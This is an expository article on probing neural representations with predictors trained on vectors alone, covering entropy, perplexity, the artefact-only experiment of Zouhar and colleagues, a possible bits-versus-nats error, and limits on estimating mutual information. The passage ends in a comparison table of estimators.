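# Measuring what a representation stores by training a predictor on it alone

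## What does it mean for a representation to store information?

A neural network that processes text turns it into lists of numbers, which preserve some of what the text contained and lose the rest. To find out how much they preserve, researchers train a second model that receives only the numbers and predicts something about the text, such as its next word or the part of speech of one of its words. If the second model does better with the numbers than with an empty input, the numbers contain information relevant to the prediction. *Fusing Sentence Embeddings Into LSTM-based Autoregressive Language Models* (Zouhar, Mosbach and Klakow, 2022) applies this idea to word prediction with an "artefact-only" model. Measuring how much better the second model does requires some language modelling and information theory.

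### From text to vector

A neural network computes in layers, each of which takes in numbers and passes new ones on. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, describes such a network by cutting it in two. The upstream part, called the encoder, maps an input text s to an intermediate activation h(s), a vector (an ordered list) of d real numbers. This vector is the representation. The downstream part maps h(s) to the network's output. The researcher chooses where to cut, so one network provides many representations of the same text, one for each layer at each position in the text. The encoder is frozen, meaning its weights don't change during the study, so the same text always yields the same vector.

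Harding notes that in machine learning any internal state of a network counts as a representation, whereas philosophers of cognitive science reserve the word for states that help to explain what a system does. Measuring what a vector stores requires only the weaker, machine-learning sense.

Software first splits the text into tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. In English, tokens mostly match words, but in other languages they tend to be smaller. For example, Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy.

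A language model takes the tokens so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, the model reads "So long and thanks for" and gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The probability of a whole text follows by multiplication, one factor per token:

p(w₁ … wₙ) = p(w₁) · p(w₂ | w₁) · … · p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

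Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The logarithm also connects this calculation to information theory.

### Measuring uncertainty

Let T stand for the thing to predict, for instance the next token, and let p(t) be the true probability that it turns out to be t. The surprise of an outcome is −log₂ p(t). An outcome that was certain carries no surprise, one with probability 1/2 carries 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 carries 10 bits. Entropy is the average surprise:

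H(T) = −Σₜ p(t) log₂ p(t)

Entropy is also the smallest average number of binary digits that any code needs to report the outcome. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this with bets on a horse race in *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of the same textbook. Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2 and in nats when they are natural, and 1 bit is about 0.693 nats.

Nobody knows the true probabilities of English. What a researcher has is a model q that approximates them, and the model's average surprise at what really happens is its cross-entropy:

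H(p, q) = −Σₜ p(t) log₂ q(t)

The true p still appears in this formula, but a sample of real text can replace it. The researcher takes N tokens of text that the model was not trained on and averages the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gave them. Cross-entropy is never lower than entropy, and the difference between them, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as q departs from p. A bad model therefore makes text look less predictable than it is, and the estimate can fall below the true entropy only by chance on a small sample.

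Papers on language models often report perplexity instead, which is 2 raised to the power of the cross-entropy in bits. A perplexity of 50 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. To convert back:

cross-entropy in bits = log₂(perplexity)

cross-entropy in nats = ln(perplexity)

Zouhar and colleagues, for example, report a perplexity of 75.40 for a predictor with an empty input and 38.55 for the same predictor with a vector from BERT, a widely studied encoder. These equal 6.24 and 5.27 bits per token, or 4.32 and 3.65 nats. The conversion matters because differences in perplexity are misleading. A fall of 37 points is large from 75 but trivial from 1,000. The difference in bits depends on the ratio of the perplexities, and halving the perplexity always removes exactly 1 bit. Here the perplexity falls by almost half, so the difference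 is 0.97 bits per token.

Jurafsky and Martin warn that perplexities are comparable only between models with identical vocabularies. The same is true of cross-entropy per token, because a vocabulary of smaller pieces spreads the uncertainty about one word over several predictions.

The last quantity connects the prediction to the vector. Write R for the representation and H(T | R) for the entropy that remains, on average, once the vector is known. The mutual information between the two is the difference:

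I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that asking how much a representation encodes about a property T naturally means asking for the mutual information between them. This is zero when the representation gives no information about T, and it can never exceed the entropy of T, H(T).

As Harding points out, it makes no sense to ask for the mutual information between a property and a single vector. A vector is informative only because the encoder would have produced a different one for a different text. Whether a representation stores information therefore depends on the encoder and a whole range of inputs. If the encoder produces the same vector for every text, that vector stores nothing, however many numbers it has.

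### Four words and one vector

Suppose the next word is north, south, east or west, each equally likely. Its entropy is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. An encoder processes the preceding text and produces a vector that narrows the options to north and south half the time, and to east and west the other half. The two remaining words are equally likely, so the entropy of the next word given the vector is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The vector therefore carries 2 − 1 = 1 bit of information about the word, which is the mutual information between them.

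That calculation assumed perfect knowledge of what the vector means. A model that has had to learn its meaning from examples will usually be less sure. Let it identify the right pair but give that pair only 80% of the probability, 0.4 for each word, and leave 0.1 for each of the two words that the vector in fact excludes. The word that comes is always one of the right pair, so the model's surprise is always the same:

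cross-entropy = −log₂ 0.4 ≈ 1.32 bits

Without the vector, the best guess is a probability of 0.25 for every word, which gives a loss of 2 bits. With the vector, this model's loss is 1.32 bits, a reduction of 0.68 bits, or 0.47 nats. The vector holds another 0.32 bits that the model doesn't use because its predictions are too cautious.

| Predictor | Probability of the word that comes | Cross-entropy (bits) | Saving over an empty input (bits) | Perplexity |
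|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty input | 0.25 | 2.00 | 0 | 4 |
| Perfect use of the vector | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 80% on the right pair | 0.40 | 1.32 | 0.68 | 2.5 |
| 80% on the wrong pair | 0.10 | 3.32 | −1.32 | 10 |

The bottom row shows a model that has learned the code backwards. It predicts worse with the vector than it would without it, even though the vector still contains its full bit of information.

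### Probes, readers and the null baseline

A model that learns to predict something from a frozen representation is usually called a probe. It is trained on pairs, each consisting of a vector h(s) and the correct answer for the text s. Training adjusts the probe's weights to lower its cross-entropy on these pairs, and the researcher then measures its cross-entropy on pairs not used in training. *Conditional probing* (2021) describes the text as a random sequence of tokens X, the representation as a deterministic function φ(X), and the probe as one member of a family of functions that map vectors to probability distributions over the answers.

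Most probes predict human-annotated labels, such as parts of speech. We use "reader" to mean any predictor trained on a representation alone, including probes and models that predict the text itself.

A reader's cross-entropy means little until there is something to compare it with. The comparison is the null baseline: the same reader, with the same training data, but with a constant in place of the representation. Zouhar and colleagues used a vector of zeros. A model whose input never changes has to give the same probabilities every time, and the best it can do is learn how often each token occurs in general. The gain is the difference between the two scores:

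gain = cross-entropy of the null baseline − cross-entropy of the reader

On a text that neither model has seen, the two differ only in that the reader receives the vector. Training has taught the reader how to interpret vectors in general, but nothing about this particular text. If the reader predicts the text better than general frequencies do, the improvement must come from the vector. That conclusion doesn't hold for a language model that also receives the preceding words. The vector may largely repeat what the model can work out from those words, so adding it could improve predictions only slightly even if it stores a lot.

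The gain is at most the mutual information I(T; R) if it is calculated by subtracting a reader's cross-entropy from the true H(T). Pimentel and colleagues show that this holds because the cross-entropy cannot fall below H(T | R). The 0.68 bits in the example are therefore a lower bound on the true 1 bit. In practice, the null baseline's cross-entropy is used in place of H(T), so a badly trained baseline would inflate the gain. This risk is usually modest because frequencies are easy to learn.

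Pimentel and colleagues use "gain" more broadly to mean the extra information in a representation compared with any chosen control. Their control is often a vector that identifies a word but carries no information about its sentence, which is much harder to beat than an empty input. Papers that use different controls can therefore report very different gains for the same encoder without contradicting each other.

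### Presence, recovery and use

A gain invites three different questions. Is the information there? Can a given reader recover it? Does the original network use it?

A change to the four-word example shows that they can differ. The vector now consists of two numbers, each +1 or −1 with equal chance. When their signs match, the next word is north or south; when they differ, it is east or west. The mutual information is still 1 bit, but neither number alone helps predict the word. A reader that can only form weighted sums of its inputs can do no better than assigning each word a probability of 0.25, so its gain is zero. A reader that can multiply the two numbers recovers the whole bit. The downstream part of the network may give both numbers a weight of zero, in which case it doesn't use the information even though it is present and recoverable.

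Whether a representation contains some information depends only on the encoder and the texts, but whether that information can be recovered also depends on the probe, the predictor trained on the representation. "Usable information" is what the best probe in a stated family can extract. Presence and recovery differ most often when a probe fails. A low score may mean that the probe was too weak, a point that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, also makes. The survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that researchers commonly take a low score to mean that the property is missing from the representation, but either explanation is possible. A solid gain on new text shows that the information is present, while the lack of a gain is only weak evidence that it is absent.

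No gain in prediction, however large, can show that the model uses the information, because a vector may contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point to the same problem in brains. Experimenters can decode the category of a seen object from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people then categorise the object. Hu and colleagues recommend intervening, by removing or altering the information and checking whether later computation changes as expected.

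Without intervening on the network, a researcher can compare a trained reader with the network's own readout, the final step that turns a vector into token probabilities. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this at every layer of a language model in *From Representation to Readout*, scoring both against the same null baseline. The trained reader already beat the baseline in the early layers. The model's own readout, applied to the same vectors, did worse than the baseline, much like the bottom row of the table, and caught up only in later layers. Dai and colleagues caution that part of the early gap arises because early vectors are not yet in the format the readout requires. A poor readout score at an early layer does not show that the information goes unused, since the layers between it and the readout may still use it.

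A similar lag appears during training. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports that in the open language model Pythia-6.9B, a probe could classify a sentence's subject as singular or plural from the model's vectors before the model's own readout expressed the difference. The probe learns from labelled examples which direction in the vector space separates singular from plural. The readout has only the direction given by its own weights for the two competing answers. Until that direction lines up with the one in the vectors, the information is available but has no effect on the choice between the answers.

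## How does artefact-only language modelling work, and what did it find?

Zouhar and colleagues wanted to improve a language model by giving it vectors from BERT as extra input. In a side experiment, they trained an artefact-only model, which received the vectors without the text, to find out how much the vectors could contribute on their own. Surprisingly, this model predicted a word worse from a vector computed from the whole sentence, including that word, than from a vector computed only from the words before it.

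### Where the word "artefact" comes from

The term dates from a survey that the same group presented at a workshop in 2021. In *Artefact Retrieval*, Zouhar, Mosbach and colleagues (2022) reviewed language systems that retrieve information from a knowledge base, such as a collection of documents, before producing an output. A network like BERT or GPT-3 stores its factual knowledge in its weights, where it is hard to separate from the ability to produce text. If the knowledge is stored outside the network, an engineer can remove a false statement or add a new one without changing the network.

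Most of these systems work in a similar way. The system turns its input into a search key, retrieves the entries that match the key, and sometimes re-ranks or averages them. The result is the artefact. Zouhar and colleagues define it as an object that depends on what the system retrieved and that can improve the model's performance. The model then estimates

p(y | x, ξ)

where x is the input, ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the artefact and y is the correct output. In language modelling, x is the preceding text and y is the next word. One system in the survey, the k-nearest-neighbour language model, searches its training data for passages that resemble the current text and notes which words followed them. It then mixes the resulting probabilities with its own:

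p = λ · p(model) + (1 − λ) · p(neighbours)

The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far the model relies on its own prediction.

"Fusion" is the survey's word for the step at which the artefact joins the computation. If the model is a chain of functions f₁ to fₙ, the two extremes are:

early fusion: fₙ(… f₂(f₁(x, ξ)) …)

late fusion: fₙ(fₙ₋₁(… f₁(x) …), ξ)

Early fusion gives every step access to the artefact, but its signal can get lost in the long computation that follows. With late fusion, a researcher can inspect the last function and see what the artefact contributed to the output.

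The survey also mentions a wider sense of "artefact", which covers anything that improves the model's predictions, whether or not it came from a knowledge base. The 2022 experiment uses this sense. Its artefact is a vector that a second network computes from the same text, without any retrieval.

### The models

BERT is trained to fill in missing words in a passage, using the text on both sides of each gap. This training produces useful vectors, but Zouhar and colleagues point out that it leaves BERT poorly suited to predicting the next word or computing the probability of a sentence. They therefore left BERT unchanged and passed its vectors to an LSTM (long short-term memory network) that predicts the next word. An LSTM is an older design that processes one token at a time and keeps a running state, a vector that summarises the text so far.

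The training data consisted of 100,000 sentences from WikiText-103, a corpus of Wikipedia articles, split into subwords from a vocabulary of 8,192. At each position in a sentence, the encoder receives the prefix, meaning the words up to that point, and returns one vector. If the sentence begins "The river floods every", the vector represents those four words and the target is the next subword, perhaps "spring". One sentence therefore supplies many training examples.

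The experiment compares four predictors, which differ in what they receive:

language model: p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

fusion model: p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁, ξₜ)

artefact-only model: p(wₜ | ξₜ)

null baseline: p(wₜ)

The fusion model combines the LSTM's state with the artefact vector. In its simplest form, concatenation, it joins the two end to end and computes the next-token probabilities from the resulting vector.

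The artefact-only model passes the artefact through three dense layers of 768 units, in which every unit takes a weighted sum of all the outputs of the previous layer, and then assigns a probability to each of the 8,192 subwords. Standard-sized BERT also produces vectors of length 768. The artefact-only model has no LSTM, so it has no memory of earlier words. When it predicts the fifth word of a sentence, its only information about the first four is what the artefact preserves.

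The null baseline is the same reader given a vector of zeros, so it can learn only how often each subword occurs. *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that the lowest possible cross-entropy for such a frequency-only, or "unigram", model equals the entropy of the token frequencies.

Zouhar and colleagues could instead have estimated the mutual information between the vector and the next word, but that has its own difficulties. They chose language modelling because it made comparison with their full models easy. The artefact-only model and the fusion model predict the same subwords of the same text, so their perplexities are directly comparable.

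### What the vectors contributed

The artefacts ranged from simple word counts to the output of large networks. A bag of words records how often each word occurs in the prefix and discards the order. TF-IDF starts from the same counts but gives more weight to words that are rare in the corpus. Zouhar and colleagues took two vectors from BERT. BERT places a special marker at the start of every input, and BERT-CLS is the vector at that marker's position, which researchers often use as a summary of the whole input. BERT-Avg is the average of the vectors at all positions. SentenceBERT is a version of BERT trained further to give sentences of similar meaning similar vectors.

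| Artefact | Artefact-only perplexity | Gain over the zero vector (bits per subword) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | 75.40 | 0 |
| Bag of words or TF-IDF | about 65 | about 0.2 |
| SentenceBERT-CLS | 53.01 | 0.51 |
| BERT-Avg | 48.34 | 0.64 |
| BERT-CLS | 38.55 | 0.97 |

The gains here take the perplexities at face value, which may be a mistake, for a reason that comes up below.

Word counts helped only a little. They indicate the topic, but the next word often depends on the last one or two words, and counts don't show which words came last. BERT-CLS gave more than four times the gain of word counts. SentenceBERT did worse than either BERT vector, perhaps because its extra training rewards ignoring differences that matter for predicting the next word. Two prefixes can mean nearly the same thing and still need different next words. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

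BERT-CLS and BERT-Avg come from the same encoder and the same text, yet their gains differ by a third of a bit. Each score therefore describes one particular vector, and 0.97 bits is not the amount of information that BERT as a whole encodes about the next word.

In the fusion model, the same vectors had far less effect. BERT-CLS lowered perplexity from 16.74, the value without a useful artefact, to 15.80. This is a gain of 0.08 bits, less than a tenth of the gain when the model had only the vector. Most of the vector's predictive information is redundant for a model that already has the prefix, and the small remainder presumably reflects what BERT learned from its much larger training.

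The models extracted less information from the vector alone than from the words themselves. The LSTM without BERT was 2.17 bits better than the null baseline, and the artefact-only model with BERT-CLS achieved 45% of that improvement. The remaining 55% can't all be attributed to information lost in BERT's encoding, because the two predictors differ in design as well as input, and a better predictor might have recovered more from the same vector.

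Zouhar and colleagues describe the fusion model's improvement as reliable, and it persisted on text from another domain. They also correlated each word's surprisal (how improbable it was under the model) with the time people took to read it. They expected the better language model to match people more closely, but the correlation stayed the same.

The evidence is thin by current standards. The training set is a small part of WikiText-103, the table of perplexities has no error bars, and one of the paper's figures is labelled as coming from a single run. The large differences between artefacts in the artefact-only column are unlikely to be due to chance. Differences of a few hundredths of a bit could be, because the table doesn't show how much the scores would change if the same models were retrained with different random seeds.

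### Comparing gains across vocabularies

Before this experiment, Roh, Oh and Lee (2020), in *Unigram-Normalized Perplexity as a Language Model Performance Measure with Different Vocabulary Sizes*, proposed scoring a language model against word frequencies by dividing its perplexity by that of a unigram model. A model no better than word frequencies gets a ratio of 1, and lower is better. They also showed that if the model's probabilities are the true ones, the expected value of the ratio's negative logarithm is the mutual information between a word and the preceding words. Zouhar and colleagues' comparison has the same form, with the vector in place of the preceding words. For BERT-CLS the ratio is 38.55 / 75.40, or 0.51, and its negative base-2 logarithm is the gain of 0.97 bits.

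Roh and colleagues hoped that the division would make scores comparable between models with different vocabularies. It would be convenient if it did, because then a gain of 0.97 bits could be set against a gain from some later study with a different tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, show that it does not. Their starting point is that a model which spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of V tokens has a loss of log V. With 8,192 subwords that is 13 bits per token, and with 32,768 it is 15 bits, although neither model has learned anything. Subtracting the unigram model's loss removes part of this dependence. What remains is clear once the gain is written in terms of bytes, the units in which a computer stores text, because the number of bytes in a text is the same for every tokenizer:

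gain per token = bytes per token × (baseline's bits per byte − reader's bits per byte)

If two readers each save a quarter of a bit per byte, and their tokenizers average three and four bytes per token, their gains are 0.75 and 1 bit per token. The baseline's bits per byte also change with the tokenizer.

An earlier study of vocabulary size supported the unigram-normalised loss by reporting that it correlated at 0.989 with bits per character, a measure that divides by the length of the text. Schaeffer and Koyejo reanalysed the study's 56 data points and found that nearly all of the correlation came from mixing small and large models, because large models do better on any measure. Once they removed the average difference between model sizes, the correlation fell to 0.057, and the two measures favoured different vocabularies at every model size.

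All the artefacts in the 2022 table share one vocabulary, so this problem doesn't affect comparisons between them. However, the figure of 0.97 bits per subword can't be compared directly with results for an encoder measured with another tokenizer.

### A vector that includes the answer

Zouhar and colleagues also tried vectors that BERT computed from more than the prefix. One came from the complete sentence, including the word to predict, and another came from the same sentence with that word masked, or replaced by BERT's marker for a missing word.

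| Text given to BERT | Artefact-only perplexity | Fusion perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 38.55 | 15.80 |
| Complete sentence | 55.43 | 12.45 |
| Complete sentence with the answer masked | 37.87 | 12.52 |

In the artefact-only column, removing the answer from BERT's input made the prediction much better. That seems impossible if the score measures how much information about the answer the vector stores.

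The explanation is that the reader doesn't know which position it is supposed to predict. Take the sentence "the dog chased the cat", and treat each word as one token. The vector for the complete sentence is the same at all five positions, but the right answers are "the", "dog", "chased", "the" and "cat". Even a reader that could reconstruct the sentence perfectly would have to give the same probabilities all five times. The best choice is to follow the frequencies within the sentence, with 0.4 for "the" and 0.2 for each of the other three words. The cross-entropy is then

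0.4 × log₂ 2.5 + 0.6 × log₂ 5 ≈ 1.92 bits

which is a perplexity of 3.8. For a sentence of n tokens that are all different, the best choice is a probability of 1/n for each, and

cross-entropy ≥ log₂ n

so the perplexity on that sentence cannot fall below n. With 30 different subwords, a perfect reader with a perfect record of the sentence would still score 30. Repeated words lower this limit somewhat, as "the" does in the example.

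The target has therefore changed, although the correct answers are the same as before. The reader predicts the next word when given a prefix vector, but when given a vector of the complete sentence it predicts, in effect, a random token of that sentence. High perplexity on the second task does not mean that the vector has lost the answer.

Masking removes the ambiguity because each position now has its own version of the sentence, with a gap at that position. BERT therefore produces a different vector for each version, and the reader can learn to predict the word that fits the gap. The prefix vector is also unambiguous, since the word to predict always follows the prefix.

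The fusion model receives the preceding words directly, so its position in the sentence is always clear. With this model, the complete sentence no longer does badly. It scores 12.45, slightly better than the 12.52 with the answer masked, as expected, but the difference is only 0.01 bits and may be noise.

A model that knew the preceding text and could reconstruct the complete sentence from the vector would predict the next word with certainty, so its perplexity would be 1. The fusion model's perplexity was far higher. Either the single BERT-CLS vector doesn't preserve the identity of each word in the sentence, or this model couldn't extract it, and perplexity alone can't show which. The text after the gap, which both longer inputs include and the prefix lacks, did improve the fusion model, by about a third of a bit over the prefix vector.

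The artefact-only reader got almost none of that benefit. Its perplexity fell only from 38.55 with the prefix to 37.87 with the masked sentence. One possible reason is that this reader must get the words on both sides of the gap from a single vector, while the fusion model has the earlier words from its LSTM and needs the vector only for the later ones.

### A possible error in the units

The null baseline's perplexity of 75.40 is surprisingly low for a model that uses only the frequency of each of the 8,192 subwords. It corresponds to 6.24 bits, compared with 13 bits for a uniform guess over the vocabulary.

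Erdogan, Gorle and colleagues (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on LLM Tokenizers*, also measured the entropy of token frequencies, using tokenizers with a vocabulary of 16,000 on English web text. They trained each tokenizer on a different amount of text and then applied it to the same 10 million characters. With byte pair encoding, a common method of building subwords by repeatedly merging frequent neighbours, the entropy rose from about 7 bits to about 10.5 as the training text grew from a thousand characters to a hundred million. The maximum for that vocabulary is 14 bits, so the tokenizer trained on the most text reached 75% of it. The 2022 baseline has an entropy of 6.24 bits, which is 48% of its own maximum and lower than the entropy of even the least-trained of these tokenizers.

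A mismatch between bits and nats would account for the difference. PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, computes cross-entropy in nats, so the program must raise e (about 2.718), not 2, to the power of the cross-entropy to get the perplexity. The sample code in *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, a guide from the language-model software company Hugging Face, does this. If a program raises 2 to the power of a cross-entropy in nats, every perplexity comes out too low.

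If this happened in the 2022 experiment, the null baseline's loss would be log₂ 75.40 = 6.24 nats, and its true perplexity would be e^6.24, or about 511. That corresponds to 9.0 bits, or 69% of the maximum, which is much closer to what Erdogan and colleagues found. A second comparison also suggests that this happened. The LSTM's reported perplexity is 0.22 times the null baseline's, and the correction would lower that ratio to 0.11. The LSTMs that Roh and colleagues tested on newspaper text had ratios of 0.12 to 0.15. This comparison is weak, because the corpora differ and Roh and colleagues predicted whole words.

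All of this is inferred from the published numbers, and Zouhar and colleagues report no such error. Something else might have lowered the figures. For instance, programs often add padding tokens to bring short sentences up to a common length, and including these in the average would make the text look more predictable than it is. Checking the line that computes perplexity in their released code should settle the question. The paper has other small inconsistencies. It gives the vocabulary as 8,192 subwords in most places and 8,196 in one, and the LSTM's state as 256 numbers in one passage and 768 in another.

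If the units are wrong, each true perplexity is the reported one raised to the power 1.44, and each gain in bits is 1.44 times the face-value figure:

| Quantity | At face value | If the reported figure is 2 to the power of a loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Null baseline, perplexity | 75.40 | 511 |
| BERT-CLS alone, perplexity | 38.55 | 194 |
| BERT-CLS alone, gain | 0.97 bits | 1.40 bits |
| LSTM without BERT, perplexity | 16.74 | 58 |
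| Fusion with BERT-CLS, perplexity | 15.80 | 54 |
| Fusion with BERT-CLS, gain | 0.08 bits | 0.12 bits |

The ranking of the artefacts and the proportions between gains are the same in either case, because every gain grows by the same factor. The fusion gain is still less than a tenth of the artefact-only gain, and BERT-CLS alone still achieves 45% of the gain the LSTM gets from the words.

However, the perplexity for the complete sentence would become 328 instead of 55.43, which would change the explanation for the poor result. For a sentence of 30 different subwords, a perfect reader scores 30. A score of 55 is fairly close to that limit, so not knowing the position would explain most of the poor result. A score of 328 is far above it, so the reader would have failed mainly because it couldn't recover the sentence's words from the vector.

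## Why not estimate mutual information instead?

Mutual information has two problems as a measure of what a vector stores, though it seems the natural choice because it doesn't depend on any particular predictor. For many networks, the mutual information between the input and the representation is the same whatever the network has learned, and large values are very hard to estimate from a sample. The gain of an artefact-only model is also an estimate of mutual information. This kind of estimate handles large values better than most, but it comes without a guarantee.

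### When every input has its own vector

Let X be the input text and R its vector. If no two texts share a vector, knowing the vector leaves no uncertainty about the text, so the mutual information I(X; R) equals the entropy H(X). H(X) depends only on the texts the researcher chose, not on the network.

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019) show in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that this happens in a large class of deterministic networks, which always give the same vector for the same input. The activation functions in these networks, the curves through which neurons pass their weighted sums, are strictly monotone, meaning that they always rise, as the S-shaped tanh and sigmoid curves do. For discrete inputs such as text, I(X; R) then equals H(X). For continuous inputs it is infinite, because specifying a continuous quantity exactly takes unlimited digits. The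 only exceptions are sets of weights that a random draw has zero probability of hitting.

The result holds even for a layer with very few neurons, since tiny differences between vectors are enough to distinguish inputs. Computers round their numbers, but a vector usually still has more than enough bits to keep inputs distinct. A sentence of 30 subwords from the 2022 experiment's vocabulary takes at most 30 × 13 = 390 bits to specify, and a vector of 768 numbers at 32 bits each has 24,576 bits.

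Goldfeld and colleagues were responding to a 2017 study by Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, who trained a small tanh network on 4,096 inputs. They reported that the network's information about its input first rose and then fell, and they credited the fall for the network's success on new data. But the true value was fixed at ln 4,096, or 8.3 nats. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had estimated it by dividing each neuron's range into 30 bins and treating activation vectors as identical if they fell in the same bin for every neuron. When Goldfeld and colleagues narrowed the bins, the curves settled at 8.3 nats. The measured fall had come from the activations for inputs of the same class moving closer together, so that more of them were treated as identical.

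Replacing the whole input with a specific target, such as a grammatical label or the next word, makes the quantity finite and easier to interpret. It may still reveal nothing about the network. As Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, point out, if every input has its own vector, then

I(T; R) = I(T; X)

and a trained network scores the same as one with random weights. The score does vary between encoders that merge texts. A bag of words gives "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" the same vector, although their likely continuations differ. It therefore has less information about the next word than an encoder that preserves the order, and mutual information would register the difference.

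### Do language models keep every prompt distinct?

Most modern language models are transformers, networks in which each position gathers information from other positions through attention. Some of their components, on their own, can give different inputs the same output. Normalisation, for example, rescales vectors, so two vectors that differ only in scale come out the same. It was therefore reasonable to expect a transformer to sometimes give two different prompts the same vector.

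*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with probability 1, different prompts have different vectors at their last token. A mapping with this property is called injective. The theorem covers decoder-only transformers, such as GPT, in which the vector at each position depends only on that position and earlier ones. It assumes a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length, starting weights drawn from a continuous distribution such as a Gaussian, and training by finitely many steps of gradient descent with step sizes between 0 and 1. Every component must also be real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that rules out functions with a sharp corner.

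The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' vectors as a function of the network's weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a negligible set. Randomly chosen weights have no chance of landing in such a set, just as a random point on a sheet of paper has no chance of landing on a given thin curve. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out "zero everywhere" by constructing one setting of the weights that separates the prompts, in which the last position attends to the first token where they differ. The number of possible prompts is finite, so the negligible sets for all pairs together are still negligible. Training doesn't undo this, because a step of gradient descent can't flatten a region with volume onto a negligible set.

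They also looked for collisions in six existing models. Among 100,000 prompts, which make about 5 billion pairs, no two last-token vectors were within 0.000001 of each other. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 at the first layer and 0.620 at the last. For two smaller models, they took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and appended every token in the vocabulary, one at a time, to each prompt. They found no collisions among the more than 343 billion resulting pairs per model.

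The theorem applies to exact real numbers, but real systems use rounded ones. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) notes that such proofs do not cover low-precision training or the clipping of weights or gradients. In tests on LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, von Strauss found no collisions at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but a few with activations rounded to 4 bits. Nikolaou and colleagues found none after rounding a model's weights to 4 bits, but this is a milder test because it does not round the vectors themselves.

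BERT isn't a decoder-only model, so the theorem doesn't settle whether its vectors keep every prefix distinct. Where the theorem does apply, a reader that gets a low score on the last-token vector can't have failed because the vector lost the text.

The information may still be very hard to extract. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote an algorithm that recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without an error. It works from left to right, running the model on candidates for the next token and keeping the one whose vector matches the vector at that position. This requires the model and the vectors at every position. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from the last vector alone to future work. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) therefore counts a model as invertible only if someone can actually find the inverse.

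### What a sample can guarantee

Suppose a method takes N pairs of observations and returns a number that, with 99% confidence, is no higher than the true mutual information. Suppose also that it is "distribution-free", so the guarantee holds wherever the data came from. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that with at least 50 pairs, such a method will return at most

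2 ln N + 5 nats

with a probability of at least 96%. For 100,000 pairs the limit is 28 nats, or 40 bits, even if the true value is in the hundreds. Doubling the sample raises the limit by only 2 bits. Guaranteeing 120 bits would take about 10¹⁷ pairs.

The reason resembles the birthday problem, the high chance that two people in a fairly small group share a birthday. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either variable, so a guaranteed minimum for mutual information is also a guaranteed minimum for entropy. Suppose that 1,000 observations are all different. They could come from a source with unlimited variety or from one with just 100 million equally likely outcomes, which would produce 1,000 different observations more than 99% of the time. The sample can't rule out the smaller source, whose entropy is 18.4 nats, and a method that guaranteed more than this would be wrong about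 that source. The theorem's limit for 1,000 observations is 18.8 nats.

This limit is a serious obstacle to measuring I(X; R) for whole texts, which have very high entropy, but not when the target is the next word. With a vocabulary of 8,192 subwords, the next subword has at most 13 bits (about 9 nats) of entropy, and with 50 observations the limit is already higher, at 12.8 nats.

### How the usual estimators fail

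Many estimators based on neural networks train a "critic" to give high scores to real pairs, such as a text and its vector, and low scores to mismatched pairs.

A contrastive estimator shows the critic one real partner among K candidates. The estimate is the average of

log (score of the real partner / mean score of all K candidates)

At best the real partner gets the whole score, which makes the ratio equal to K, the number of candidates. The estimate therefore can't exceed log K, however much information there is. With 128 candidates, the limit is 7 bits. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* that the method gives a valid lower bound, but one that is far below the true value when the information is large.

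Two other estimators, MINE and NWJ (after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan), have no such ceiling, but they are unstable. Both average an exponential of the critic's score over mismatched pairs. Almost every such pair contributes next to nothing, while a rare one that happens to fit contributes a huge amount, and a small sample will probably miss it. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, proved that even with a perfect critic, the variance of the NWJ estimate from n samples is at least

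(eᴵ − 1) / n

where I is the true mutual information in nats. MINE has the same limit for large n. Getting the variance down to 1 takes at least 22,000 samples if the true value is 10 nats, and 485 million if it is 20.

McAllester and Stratos compared estimators on artificial data, pairs of 128-dimensional random vectors whose mutual information they could calculate exactly. Each estimator received 128 pairs at every training step. They tuned each one using the right answer, so the results show it at its best:

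| Estimator | True value 4.13 nats | True value 18.41 nats | True value 106.29 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.73 | 4.82 | 4.85 |
| MINE | 2.57 | 9.38 | 34.56 |
| NWJ | 1.99 | 9.25 | 50.46 |
| Difference of cross-entropies | 4.13 | 18.42 | 104.16 |

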